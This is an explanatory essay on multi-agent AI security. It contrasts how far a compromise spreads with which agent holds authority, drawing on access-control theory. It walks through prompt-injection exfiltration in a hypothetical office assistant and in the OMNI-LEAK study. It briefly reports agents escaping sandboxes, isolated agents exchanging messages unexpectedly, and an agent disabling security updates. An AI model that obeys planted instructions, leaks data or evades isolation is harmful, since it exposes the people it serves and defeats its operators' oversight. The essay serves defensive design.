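# Treating a multi-agent system as a single agent for security: what it shows about compromise and where it misleads about authority

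## What it means to count several AI agents as one actor

Under the single-actor model, a security team treats a group of cooperating AI agents as one actor that holds every permission its members hold. If an attacker takes over one agent, the team plans as though the attacker has taken over all of them. This assumption goes into the team's threat model, a description of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The assumption is close to the truth for some groups of agents and overstates the danger considerably for others. People who accept that two agents could fall to the same attack also sometimes wrongly infer that one is allowed to act on permission given to the other.

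### Agents and what they share

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, running in a loop with software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. A chatbot without this loop answers and stops. Software called a harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, and it may hold some actions until a person approves them. An operator can start many copies of an agent from one specification. Each running copy has its own context (the text it is currently working from) and behaves as a separate agent, so two agents can run on the same model but hold different information.

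A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect what each other does or knows. In the formal model in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), each agent has a language model, a set of tools and a memory. A user *u* can send a query *q* to an agent *a*, written (*u*, *q*, *a*). An agent can call a tool *t* with arguments *args*, written (*a*, *t*, *args*), or send a message *msg* to another agent, written (*a*₁, *a*₂, *msg*). A single-agent system has queries and tool calls but no messages between agents.

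In many multi-agent systems, one agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into pieces, hands each piece to a specialist agent and combines the results. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) examines a design in which only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system and each specialist has no information about the others. This limits what a compromised specialist can do by itself, but it also makes the orchestrator a single point of control, so the whole system depends on the orchestrator staying reliable.

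Agents may be connected by shared memory, credentials or machines as well as by messages. When agents share memory, one writes a summary, a plan or a history that another reads later. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, treats this as a separate route for attacks because stored text can bring back an attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended. Credentials are the secret keys or tokens that agents use to prove who they are to other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists keys shared by several agents among those that attackers can steal. If agents share machines or run in environments that aren't properly separated, an attacker who breaks into one environment can move into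 another.

Deliberately designed systems of this kind were still fairly rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups and found that organisations had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, since some start worker agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. But agents that serve different employees can also interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, so a firm can end up with a multi-agent system without planning one.

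### The office assistant

Suppose that a firm runs an office assistant consisting of four agents.

| Agent | Job | What the firm's systems let it do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Opens mail from outside the firm | Read incoming messages and report on them |
| Planner | Assigns work | Send tasks to the other agents |
| Records agent | Looks up customers | Read the whole customer database |
| Mailer | Sends mail outside the firm | Write to any outside address |

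The planner is the orchestrator, and the other three agents exchange messages only with it.

A sales manager authorises the planner to obtain a summary of one customer's record for internal use. Meanwhile, the reader opens a message from outside that looks like an ordinary enquiry but contains a line telling the assistant to send the entire customer list to an outside address. If the reader passes this line on as a task, the planner may ask the records agent for the list and then ask the mailer to send it. Neither request need look odd to the agent that receives it, because the records agent routinely looks up customers and the mailer routinely sends mail.

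The message is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that an agent must first decide which text is instruction and which is data, and that if it does this unreliably, every later safeguard is weaker. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in a web page, a document or, as here, a piece of mail, and waits for an agent to fetch it.

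Naik and colleagues built and attacked a system much like this one. It had an orchestrator, an agent that queried a staff database and an agent that sent e-mail. Its access controls opened the private part of the database only when a privileged user made the request. The researchers placed an instruction in the public part. When a privileged user later asked an innocent question, the database agent read the instruction, fetched the private data and prompted the orchestrator to have it e-mailed out. With most of the models tested, a single planted instruction was enough to leak the data, even though the access controls worked as designed.

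### Damage and permission

An agent is compromised when an attacker determines its behaviour, or when it pursues an aim that its operator did not give it. The second condition covers agents that go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

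The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker could read, change or do after compromising it. The mailer's blast radius is outgoing mail. An attacker who controlled only the mailer could send anyone email in the firm's name, but would have no customer list to attach.

An agent has permission to do whatever the system technically lets it do, but it has authority to do only what someone entitled to decide has allowed, for a stated purpose. The records agent has permission to read every customer's entry, because the database will answer any query it sends. The sales manager's request authorised it only to read one entry and summarise it for use inside the firm. Agents commonly hold more permission than anyone has authorised them to use on a given day, because granting access to a whole database once is easier than granting it row by row as requests come in.

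A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows that even a single agent can have permission to do something that the person asking has no authority to order. A firm gives an update agent broad write access to its computers' file systems so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Its permissions allow the deletion, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group and has no authority to order it.

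Specialists in access control often use "authority" in a different sense, which can easily mislead people who read their work alongside writing on AI agents. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permission as a direct right of access and authority as the effects that a program can cause, directly or through other programs, which is closer to reach. In its example, a program called Alice has permission to read a file and a program called Bob does not. Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read it, though nobody has decided that Bob should see the file. An August 2026 mailing-list exchange between Karp and Miller (2026) and others still uses the word this way, and includes the remark that someone who may invoke a service has the authority to make whatever database update the service performs in response. In this sense, an attacker who can get the customer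 list through the planner has authority over it, even though the attacker has none in the ordinary sense.

A principal is a person, program or agent to which a security system attributes requests. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined it as the entity that receives authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Writers on AI agents use the word in two ways. For Reid and colleagues, the principal is the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, so the sales manager would qualify and the planner would not. For Yang and colleagues, it is any participant that others can address separately, so all four agents are principals even if they run on one model. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build every agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, so that the logs can show which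 agent made each request. Delegation means that one principal lets another act for it within stated limits. The sales manager delegates to the planner, which delegates the lookup to the records agent.

The remaining term, trust boundary, means a point where something outside the sender's control checks a message or request. Suppose the firm's mail server refuses any attachment that contains customer data unless a named employee has approved it. That check creates a trust boundary between the mailer and the outside world, and a compromised mailer cannot get past it with a persuasive message. An instruction to the records agent to "be careful with unusual requests" is much weaker, because the check then takes place inside another language model, which a well-written message from a compromised planner may persuade too. According to Jing and colleagues, in a sound arrangement between two agents,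 a message remains a "bounded contribution" to the receiving agent's work. The failure begins when the receiving agent treats the message as trusted reasoning by default.

### What an attacker could reach, and who allowed what

The planted message raises two questions. One is about the attacker's reach, meaning what the attacker could see, alter or send after gaining control of the reader, or of the planner through the reader. The answer depends on how the agents are linked, what they are permitted to do and how often they obey planted instructions. An engineer could in principle find it by testing, without interviewing the sales manager.

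The other question, about authority, is who allowed the planner to obtain customer data, how much of it, and for what purpose. Testing the software will not answer this, because the answer depends on what the sales manager decided and on any rules the firm has about who may decide such things. The manager allowed a summary of one record for internal use. Nobody allowed anyone to export the list, and that would be true even if the attack had fully succeeded.

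Either question can have a worrying answer when the other does not. The planner might misread the manager's request and mail the summary to the customer, which would exceed its authority with no attacker involved and hardly any damage. Or the four agents might be so tightly connected that an attacker who took over one would control them all, even though in daily use each did exactly what its users had authorised. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two problems in their list of system-level risks. Containment failure occurs when an attacker's influence escapes the agent where it entered and remains effective elsewhere. Transitive authorisation failure occurs when instructions or delegated powers pass between agents and produce effects outside their original purpose or scope. Yang and colleagues add that one can lead to the other, as it would in the office assistant.

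An insurer can sensibly count a terrace of wooden houses as one fire risk, since a fire in any of them is likely to reach the rest, but this doesn't give the residents keys to each other's front doors. Similarly, treating several agents as one actor helps in judging how far a compromise could spread, but not in determining which agent may access what. Yang and colleagues' transitive authorisation failure concerns the second question.

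### A choice of unit

Computer security has always required choosing what to count as one unit. Miller and Shapiro use "subject" for the smallest unit of computation to which a system can give its own access rights. Depending on the system, they note, this may be all the processes that a user account runs or just one of them. Saltzer and Schroeder used "protection group" for a principal that several people may use, which did not imply that those people were one person.

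An analyst has the same freedom with agents, and can draw the line around each of the four agents, around the records agent and the mailer together, or around the whole assistant, depending on the purpose. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures arise only from the interaction between agents, so inspecting the agents one at a time will not reveal them. But an analyst can study the whole system without treating it as a single actor. Yang and colleagues take the complete run of a multi-agent system as their unit of analysis and still follow an attack from one agent to the next. The single-actor model discards the internal detail needed to do this, but gives the analyst a simple estimate that errs on the side of caution. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the agents are connected.

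Counting several agents as one actor implies nothing about minds. Words such as "actor", "plan" and "collude" are shorthand for patterns of behaviour, and Reid and colleagues state that their use of such terms implies no human-like understanding, intent or moral agency in the software. Four agents that count as one in a threat model need not share a goal, a memory or even a model. They also do not become a legal person. Reid and colleagues leave legal personhood to lawyers and lawmakers, and treat it as a question that arises when an agent operates with no accountable person or organisation behind it. The office assistant has a firm behind it, whether the security team counts one actor or several.

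## When a compromise of one agent should be counted as a compromise of all

To work out how far an attacker could get, a security team can draw a map of its agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if someone who controls the first can take over the second. On the office assistant's map, one arrow runs from the reader to the planner, because the planner may act on an instruction that the reader passes along. Two more run from the planner to the records agent and the mailer. An attacker who starts at the reader can therefore take over the other three agents, while one who starts at the mailer can't take over any others unless the planner also follows instructions in the mailer's reports.

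Let P(*a*) be the permissions of agent *a*, and let R(*a*) be the set of agents that an attacker can reach from *a* by following arrows, counting *a* itself. The blast radius of *a* is the union of the permissions of every agent in that set:

BR(*a*) = ⋃ P(*b*), over every agent *b* in R(*a*)

The union of the agents' permissions matters because some harms require two agents' permissions at once. Leaking the customer list, for instance, requires both the records agent's permissions and the mailer's.

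Suppose that agents *a* and *b* can each take over the other without fail. An attacker who starts at either agent can then reach everything reachable from the other by taking over that agent first. So R(*a*) = R(*b*), and the two agents have the same blast radius. An analyst can replace them with a single node that holds both sets of permissions without changing any blast radius on the map, including those of agents outside the pair. The same argument works for a group of any size in which every agent can take over every other, so the single-actor model is exactly right about the reach of such a group.

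Many arrows run only one way or work only some of the time. Merging the reader with the mailer would imply that an attacker who compromises the mailer can reach the customer database, even though no arrow leads back there. And if two agents can take each other over only half the time, an attacker who compromises one is certain to get that agent's permissions but has only a 50% chance of getting the other's. It then matters which agent was compromised, and a merged node doesn't record that.

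### What makes agents interchangeable to an attacker

A shared credential is the most direct route from one agent to another. If the reader and the records agent use the same key, the database can't distinguish between them and gives both the same permissions, whatever their assigned tasks. An attacker who controls the reader therefore has the records agent's access to the database without needing to control the records agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises firms to avoid shared and long-lived credentials for this sort of reason, and to have the affected system independently decide what each request may do.

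A compromise of one agent can also spread to others on the same machine if nothing separates them, since an attacker who can run commands as the reader can look for the planner's files and keys on the same disk. Running each agent in its own harness doesn't solve this because, as OpenAI notes, a harness provides no isolation by itself. Isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in. Many harnesses offer a sandbox, which limits what an agent's process can read, write and contact. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar reports that most leave it off by default and that agents have escaped from sandboxes on several occasions. Even an agent that can't escape its sandbox can still misuse the tools and keys it needs for its job.

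Memory that every agent can write to connects agents that never exchange a message. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain faults in multi-agent systems, describes this happening even when each agent gets its permissions from a single parent. An agent in one branch saves a file to a shared workspace, and agents in other branches read it and act on it. A chart of who delegates to whom would not show these connections. McKerchar sorts injections by how far they spread: some end with the session, some enter an agent's memory and affect every later session, and some spread through a shared store to any agent that reads it, possibly on systems the firm doesn't control.

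The remaining condition is that agents obey each other's messages without a check. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why they often do. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text it has fetched as one long sequence, and it can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Willison adds that models don't behave the same way every time. Messages are therefore a weaker reason for treating agents as one than shared keys or an unprotected machine, because a stolen key works whenever the attacker uses it, but the success rate of a malicious message has to be measured.

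A compromise of one agent should be counted as a compromise of any agent it can influence, unless a trust boundary separates them. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a boundary that lets an action proceed only if every principal that influenced it has permission for it. Without such a boundary, an attacker's reach grows with the union of the principals' permissions, but this rule grants only the permissions they all share. The paper proves that no action can get around the rule, provided that every action passes through a check that consults current permissions and approves the exact action that then runs. The system must also record what influenced each decision, and that record must survive when agents copy or summarise text. This last requirement looks hard to meet in practice, because any line of a long shared history may have influenced the decision of a planner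 that read it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) instead shrinks permissions at every handoff. Each agent in a chain of delegation has a scope, meaning the resources it may use, and a damage budget. The infrastructure gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and subtracts from the budget before each action. An agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose scores don't exceed its remaining budget. Since a child's scope and budget can never exceed its parent's, its maximum blast radius is always a subset of the parent's, and someone who compromises an agent deep in the chain can do only what that agent's position allows. This containment fails if the parent obeys text planted in the child's reply, because the attacker can then act through the parent, whose limits are looser.

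### Islands, sharing and theft

Computer scientists worked on the same problem for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, began with the many stories of "secure" systems that attackers had broken within hours. They blamed informal reasoning about the basic operations for passing permissions, which look simple but can combine in very complicated ways. They instead used a model simple enough for exact proofs, now known as the take-grant model.

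Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets it out as a graph. Some nodes are subjects, which can act (users, for example), and the others are objects, such as files, which can't. A labelled arrow from one node to another shows what rights the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, there are two special ones, "take" and "grant", and only four rules can change the graph:

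- Take: if *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* holds.
- Grant: if *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- Create: a subject can make a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can delete rights that it holds over another node.

An island is a maximal group of subjects joined by take or grant arrows, regardless of the arrows' direction. Bishop writes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has.

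A take arrow appears to let rights move in only one direction, but they can move in both if the two agents cooperate. Suppose the planner may take rights from the records agent, but the records agent may not take rights from the planner. The records agent can still acquire the planner's rights. It creates a new object to serve as a drop box and gives itself take and grant rights over it. The planner takes the grant right over the drop box from the records agent and uses it to place one of its own rights in the box. The records agent then takes that right out.

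For graphs that contain only subjects, Lipton and Snyder proved in 1977 that *p* can acquire a right exactly when some subject holds it and a path of take or grant arrows joins that subject to *p*. Jones and colleagues' theorem also covers graphs with passive objects, where rights can cross from one island to another over a "bridge", a path of objects whose take and grant arrows follow certain patterns. A shared folder can form a bridge if one subject can put rights into it and another can take them out. A computer can decide either case in time proportional to the size of the graph.

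The island is the closest idea in access-control theory to a cluster that counts as one actor. But its theorem assumes what Snyder calls perfect cooperation from every subject. That assumption is reasonable for agents that an attacker already controls and for agents that do whatever their neighbours ask, but not for a records agent that refuses to hand over its key.

Snyder therefore asked when a right can be stolen. In a theft, the thief starts without the right, and nobody who held it at the outset ever grants it to anyone. Snyder proved that theft is possible only if the thief can acquire the take right over a holder. That is enough unless the thief is a passive object, which also needs a subject that can pass rights to it. Snyder allows the holder to help with the theft, because a holder "could be duped into participating". Suppose the records agent never gives away its right to the database,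 but lets the reader take rights from a helper program that may take rights from the records agent. The reader can acquire the helper's take right over the records agent and use it to take the database right. The records agent gave away only access to a helper, which might have looked harmless.

A theft in this sense still assumes that everyone except the holders cooperates fully. Snyder also showed how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can move, which he called the number of conspirators, as the shortest path through a second graph built from the first. Moving one right within an island may take two conspirators, while moving another may take a dozen. This number is useful to a defender because each conspirator is another agent the attacker must control or fool, but the single-actor model sets it to one for every right.

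Information can also travel even when no rights are transferred, and Bishop gives separate rules for this. Under the "pass" rule, a subject that can read from one place and write to another may carry information between them. That is enough for the planted message in the office assistant to work, because the agents pass the customer list along as text and none of them gains a permission. An engineer who checked only whether the mailer could ever acquire the right to read the database would correctly conclude that it could not, but would miss the leak.

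### Why no test covers every system

The take-grant model allows a quick test because it has only four fixed rules. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines what happens when designers can write their own rules. It describes a system as a table, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the subject's rights to the object in each cell. Designers write commands that check whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carry out a list of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

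Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every protection system, whether a right can leak. The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape. A line of subjects represents the tape, with each subject owning the next. The symbol on each square is represented by a right that the subject has over itself, and so is the machine's current state. Each move the machine can make has a command that changes these rights to match, and when the machine moves past the last subject, a command creates a new one. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do that, none can determine whether an arbitrary protection system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also point out that it is possible to build a single fixed system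 for which no algorithm can determine safety from every starting configuration.

Despite this result, an analyst may well be able to prove that a particular system is safe in a particular state, and some classes of system have tests that always work. If no command can create anything new, safety is decidable, though the worst cases probably take far too long to compute. A ban on creation isn't always necessary, since subjects in the take-grant model can create nodes without limit and the safety test still runs quickly.

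It follows that no single tool can determine, for every AI agent platform and every set of rules, whether permissions could spread. A firm with four agents and a fixed list of permissions can still work out what each agent could acquire. This becomes harder if agents can start other agents, install tools or grant access under ad hoc rules. The firm would do better to restrict those rules to a kind that people know how to analyse.

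Harrison and colleagues note that the test, applied naively, will report almost everything as unsafe, because a subject that already holds a right can usually pass it on. They suggest deleting "reliable" subjects from the table first and asking what the rest could do. In the single-actor model, by contrast, no member of the cluster counts as reliable. This is sensible when every member reads text from outside, but too strict when an attacker can't reach some members.

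### The office assistant in numbers

Suppose that the planted message has compromised the reader. The instruction must then pass from the reader to the planner, from the planner to the records agent, and from the planner to the mailer. Say that each handoff succeeds half the time, independently of the others. (The figure is only for illustration, and measured rates vary from model to model.)

The reader is certain to be compromised, and the planner is compromised with probability 0.5. The records agent is compromised only if the planner is and the next handoff also works, which has probability 0.25. The same is true of the mailer. The expected number of compromised agents is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2, out of four. A leak requires both the records agent and the mailer to be compromised, so all three handoffs must work, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.25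 would give half the correct figure, because it treats the records agent and the mailer as independent when both depend on the planner.

Under the single-actor model, these figures would be four agents and a certain leak, which overstates the chance of a leak from one message eightfold. But an attacker can usually send more than one message. If each handoff works with probability *p*, the expected number of compromised agents is 1 + *p* + 2*p*², and a single message causes a leak with probability *p*³. The last column below assumes 20 messages that each compromise the reader and otherwise succeed or fail independently.

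| Chance that each handoff works | Expected agents compromised | Chance of a leak, one message | Chance of a leak, 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 3.52 | 0.729 | over 0.999 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |

If an injected instruction has an even chance of surviving each handoff, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get the list, so counting the four agents as one is close to the truth. If the chance is one in ten, counting them as one is still far too pessimistic after 20 messages. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A planner that refuses one version of an instruction may refuse them all, while an attacker who can see what fails may do better each time. Willison has repeated attacks in mind when he dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of injections, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

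Suppose all four agents now share one key, which both the database and the mail server accept. The messages between agents work as before, so the expected number of compromised agents is still 2, and a team that tracked only this number would see no change. But if the reader can connect to both servers, it can now fetch the list and send it out without the other agents, which raises the chance of a leak from 0.125 to 1.

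### Splitting dangerous abilities between agents

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into stealing the data. Because nobody knows how to block prompt injections completely, he advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination.

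Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule about three properties: A (processing untrustworthy input), B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (communicating externally, widened here to include changing state). Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, a person must supervise it or there must be another reliable check. Meta's travel assistant, for instance, has A and B because it reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so the user must confirm every booking.

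Willison and Meta both write mainly about one agent at a time. A developer who splits the abilities among several agents may seem to satisfy the rule without preventing a leak. In the office assistant, the reader has A, the records agent has B and the mailer has C, so each has only one property where the rule allows two. The assistant can still leak the customer list because the planner carries text between them. The planner would probably pass a hasty inspection because its only tools are messages to the other agents, but through those messages it reads what strangers wrote, obtains private data and sends mail.

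If the first agent's notes contain the planted instruction, a handoff carries it into the second agent's fresh context window. A developer could still argue from the wording of Meta's rule that each handoff begins a new session, but Meta's explanation of the rule is a better guide. The rule is meant to stop an attack from completing the path from A to B to C, and it makes no difference to the attacker whether that path runs through one agent or four. The rule should therefore apply to everything on the map that an attacker can reach from an agent that reads untrusted text. If those agents together have all three properties, dividing the work between them has at best made an attack less likely.

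A real boundary changes this. The firm could allow the reader to return only a customer number and one of five fixed categories, such as "complaint" or "billing question". The reader then couldn't pass on an instruction to export the customer list, although the writer of the message could still choose the category and perhaps point the assistant to the wrong customer. McKerchar makes the same point about Dual LLM, a design that keeps a model that reads untrusted text apart from one that holds privileges. It offers strong protection only if the interface between the two is extremely tight, and the protection weakens as developers loosen that interface. Alternatively, instead of restricting what the reader returns, the firm could have its mail server block outgoing customer data.

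Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change breaks the path. For example, the agent might browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently disable communication before it opens internal systems. For an agent in a cluster, "communication" has to include messages to other agents. Otherwise it can pass private data to another agent that can still communicate externally.

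The rule has a gap even for a single agent. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labels it safe to combine untrusted input with the power to change things, although that combination can do harm without any private data. Even if the firm removed the records agent, a planted message could still get the mailer to send fraudulent invoices in the firm's name. Meta says the rule supplements, rather than replaces, older principles such as least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs.

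### Too much reach, and too little

The single-actor model overstates the harm from a compromise wherever a boundary holds. OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, everything it can access or do, from its effective blast radius, the harm still possible with controls in place. Adding up a cluster's permissions measures something closer to the reachable surface. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between the two in a four-agent pipeline. Their attack always compromised one agent's judgement but never led to an unsafe action while a separate authorisation check was on. Controls don't prevent every harm, though. If a person must approve each outgoing message, the customer list stays inside the firm, but an agent may already have read records it should not have.

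Overstating how far a compromise has spread can lead an operator to shut down agents that were unaffected. *Airlock* describes a home system in which a planner supplies a schedule and an assistant uses it to operate lamps. A separate automation agent runs two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. Suppose a bad entry in the schedule gets into the assistant's memory. An operator who treats the whole system as one compromised actor and blocks all device commands will protect the lamps, but will also stop the automation agent, which the fault didn't affect. Cancelling only the queued commands does too little, because the assistant will issue more from the same bad entry. The operator needs to know which later work depends on that entry, and a model that merges all the agents into a single node can't show this.

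The same model can also make a team too confident, because people tend to read it as the worst case. The sum of a cluster's permissions is the worst case only if the list of agents is complete, their permissions don't grow, and no arrow leads out of the group. If an agent in another department reads the assistant's shared folder, that agent's permissions belong in the total too. Unplanned channels are the hardest to include. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated turned out to be exchanging messages. Bishop calls a model "safe" if no sequence of its rules leads to a leak, but calls a system "secure" only if its model is safe and the system behaves as the model describes. A proof about the map can't establish that the system behaves that way.

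Permissions can grow without anyone granting them deliberately. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends that firms keep new abilities switched off until someone has reviewed them. It also advises testing tools in combination. For example, an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass controls the firm has placed on other tools. If agents can install tools or start new agents, the team has to count the permissions they could acquire as well as those they hold.

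The map also doesn't show that agents running on the same model can fail in the same way without any contact. An attacker who sends the same message to two such agents may compromise both, even though no arrow connects them.

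## Why one agent's authority does not become another's

A security team that treats the office assistant as one actor accepts the rule "if agent A is compromised, assume that agent B is too". This is often good advice about damage, but it does not justify the conclusions people may also draw from it about what the agents may do for one another: that B may do whatever someone allowed A to do, that A's approval counts as B's, that an instruction from A has the same authority as one from the person who instructs A, or that B is answerable for what A did.

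### The four conclusions in the office

Suppose the sales manager authorised the planner to have a customer record summarised, and the mailer now asks the records agent for that record. The planner's permission does not extend to the mailer, because the manager decided nothing about the mailer and may not want the record to reach an agent that writes to strangers. Any attack that compromises the planner might well compromise the mailer too, but that does not make them one actor when the records agent decides who may have the record.

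The argument also implies that a security flaw can grant authority, which is absurd because authority comes from a decision by someone entitled to make it. Suppose an engineer carelessly moves the planner and the mailer onto one machine with nothing to separate them, so that an attacker who takes over one can take over the other. If that gave the mailer the planner's authority, the engineer would have widened the manager's instruction by misconfiguring a server, and would narrow it again by fixing the server. An attacker could even create authority by finding a new route between two agents.

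One agent's approval also should not count as another's. Suppose the firm requires two approvals before a customer file goes out. The records agent confirms that the file contains only what someone asked for, and the mailer confirms the address. If the records agent's approval also counted as the mailer's, the file could go out before anyone had checked the address. The rule about compromise is a reason for more checking here, because two approvals give less protection than they seem to if one attack can compromise both agents. The firm may want a person to give one of them.

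Suppose the planner tells the records agent that the manager wants the entire customer list. The records agent has only the planner's report to go on. Although the planner takes instructions from the manager and may usually relay them correctly, it may have misread this request or picked up the planted message. The request would have the manager's authority only with proof that the manager had allowed the planner to make it. Some AI developers already tell their models to treat an approval relayed by another agent only as a report that someone approved.

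If the list does leak, an investigator who knows only that "the office assistant" leaked it can't tell which agent's instructions to fix or whose keys to withdraw. The firm is responsible for all four agents because it chose to run them, and would be even if no attack could spread between them. If another company ran the mailer, the risk of a shared compromise wouldn't by itself make that company responsible for the reader's mistakes. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They write that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

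### Speaking for, quoting and acting for

Computer scientists worked out a logic for these distinctions in the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a guard in front of every resource. The guard has to establish who made a request and whether the resource's access rule allows them to make it. This is hard when a request has passed through several machines, because the guard receives it from the last one and must work out on whose behalf that machine is making it.

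In the logic, "A says *s*" means that the system may proceed as though principal A had made the statement *s*, which can be a request such as "read this file". Principals include people, machines, programs, encryption keys and groups. The logic relates and combines them in several ways:

- **A speaks for B** (A ⇒ B): whenever A says something, the system may conclude that B says it too. The signing key on the manager's laptop speaks for the manager.
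- **A and B jointly** (A ∧ B) say something only if each of them says it. The two approvals for an outgoing customer file form a joint statement.
- **A quoting B** (A | B) says something if A says that B says it. The planner's report of the manager's wishes is a quotation. It doesn't show that the manager said anything, because, as Lampson and colleagues note, A "could be mistaken or lying".
- **B for A** says something if A has delegated to B, B has accepted, and B says that A says it. This would cover a planner that asks for a record on the manager's behalf and can prove that the manager agreed.

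Speaking for someone is a very strong relation because it covers every statement. A principal can hand this power to another by declaring it, but Lampson and colleagues advise doing so only if the principal trusts the recipient as much as itself. Otherwise, the principal should hand over something weaker, such as a delegation.

To delegate, the manager first declares that the planner, when it quotes the manager, speaks for a new principal called "planner for manager". The planner must then explicitly accept, because requests from the new principal draw partly on the planner's own authority, which it shouldn't lend by accident. The new principal is distinct from both the planner and the manager, so the customer database can have a separate rule for it. The database might accept a request from "planner for manager" but refuse one from the planner acting alone, or quoting the manager without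 proof. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, a delegation typically expired after about 30 minutes unless the person or program that gave it renewed it.

### What merging the agents would assert

Two principals are equal in this logic exactly when each speaks for the other. To merge the four agents for purposes of authority is therefore to assert that each one speaks for the other three, which makes twelve claims in all. Suppose the firm has also let the planner use the manager's login, so that the planner speaks for the manager. The planted message then becomes an order from the manager in three steps:

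1. The reader passes the planted line on as a task, so the reader says "send the customer list".
2. The merger makes the reader speak for the planner, so the planner says it.
3. The planner speaks for the manager, so the manager says it.

An attacker who actually took over the planner could get the same result by using the login. But if the agents are treated as one, the order counts as the manager's even if the planner spotted the attack and refused to pass the order on, and a guard that treated them this way would have to ignore the refusal.

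Reach analysis does not depend on any of the twelve claims, because an arrow on the team's map shows only who can take over whom. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) defines a relation close to this one, in which A is at least as powerful as B in practice. The relation holds if A could make B assert a contradiction by asserting one itself. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, A could then make B assert anything.

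If A speaks for B, then A is at least as powerful as B in practice. The converse does not hold, and Abadi and colleagues explain why they wouldn't want it to. Nothing stops the planner from falsely claiming that the manager ordered an export, so in practice the planner is at least as powerful as "the planner quoting the manager". If the converse held, everything the planner says on its own account would count as a report of the manager's words, which is absurd. The four mistaken conclusions all depend on the same invalid inference from what one agent could bring about to what the system should attribute to another.

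Putting the agents in a group doesn't supply the missing claims either. In both papers, a member of a group speaks for the group, so if the firm created a group called "office assistant", any access rule that named it would admit all four agents. But the fact that the reader and the mailer both speak for the group doesn't imply that the reader speaks for the mailer. That would follow only if the group also spoke for the mailer. Abadi and colleagues also decline to adopt a general rule that groups can hand on their authority, because any member could then add new members, and a compromised reader could add a fifth agent chosen by the attacker.

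### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when one program acts for several parties. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and to let it save them, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

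A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave the compiler that name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. The compiler's code had been correct when it was written, but according to Hardy it became wrong when the operators added the licence that granted this permission.

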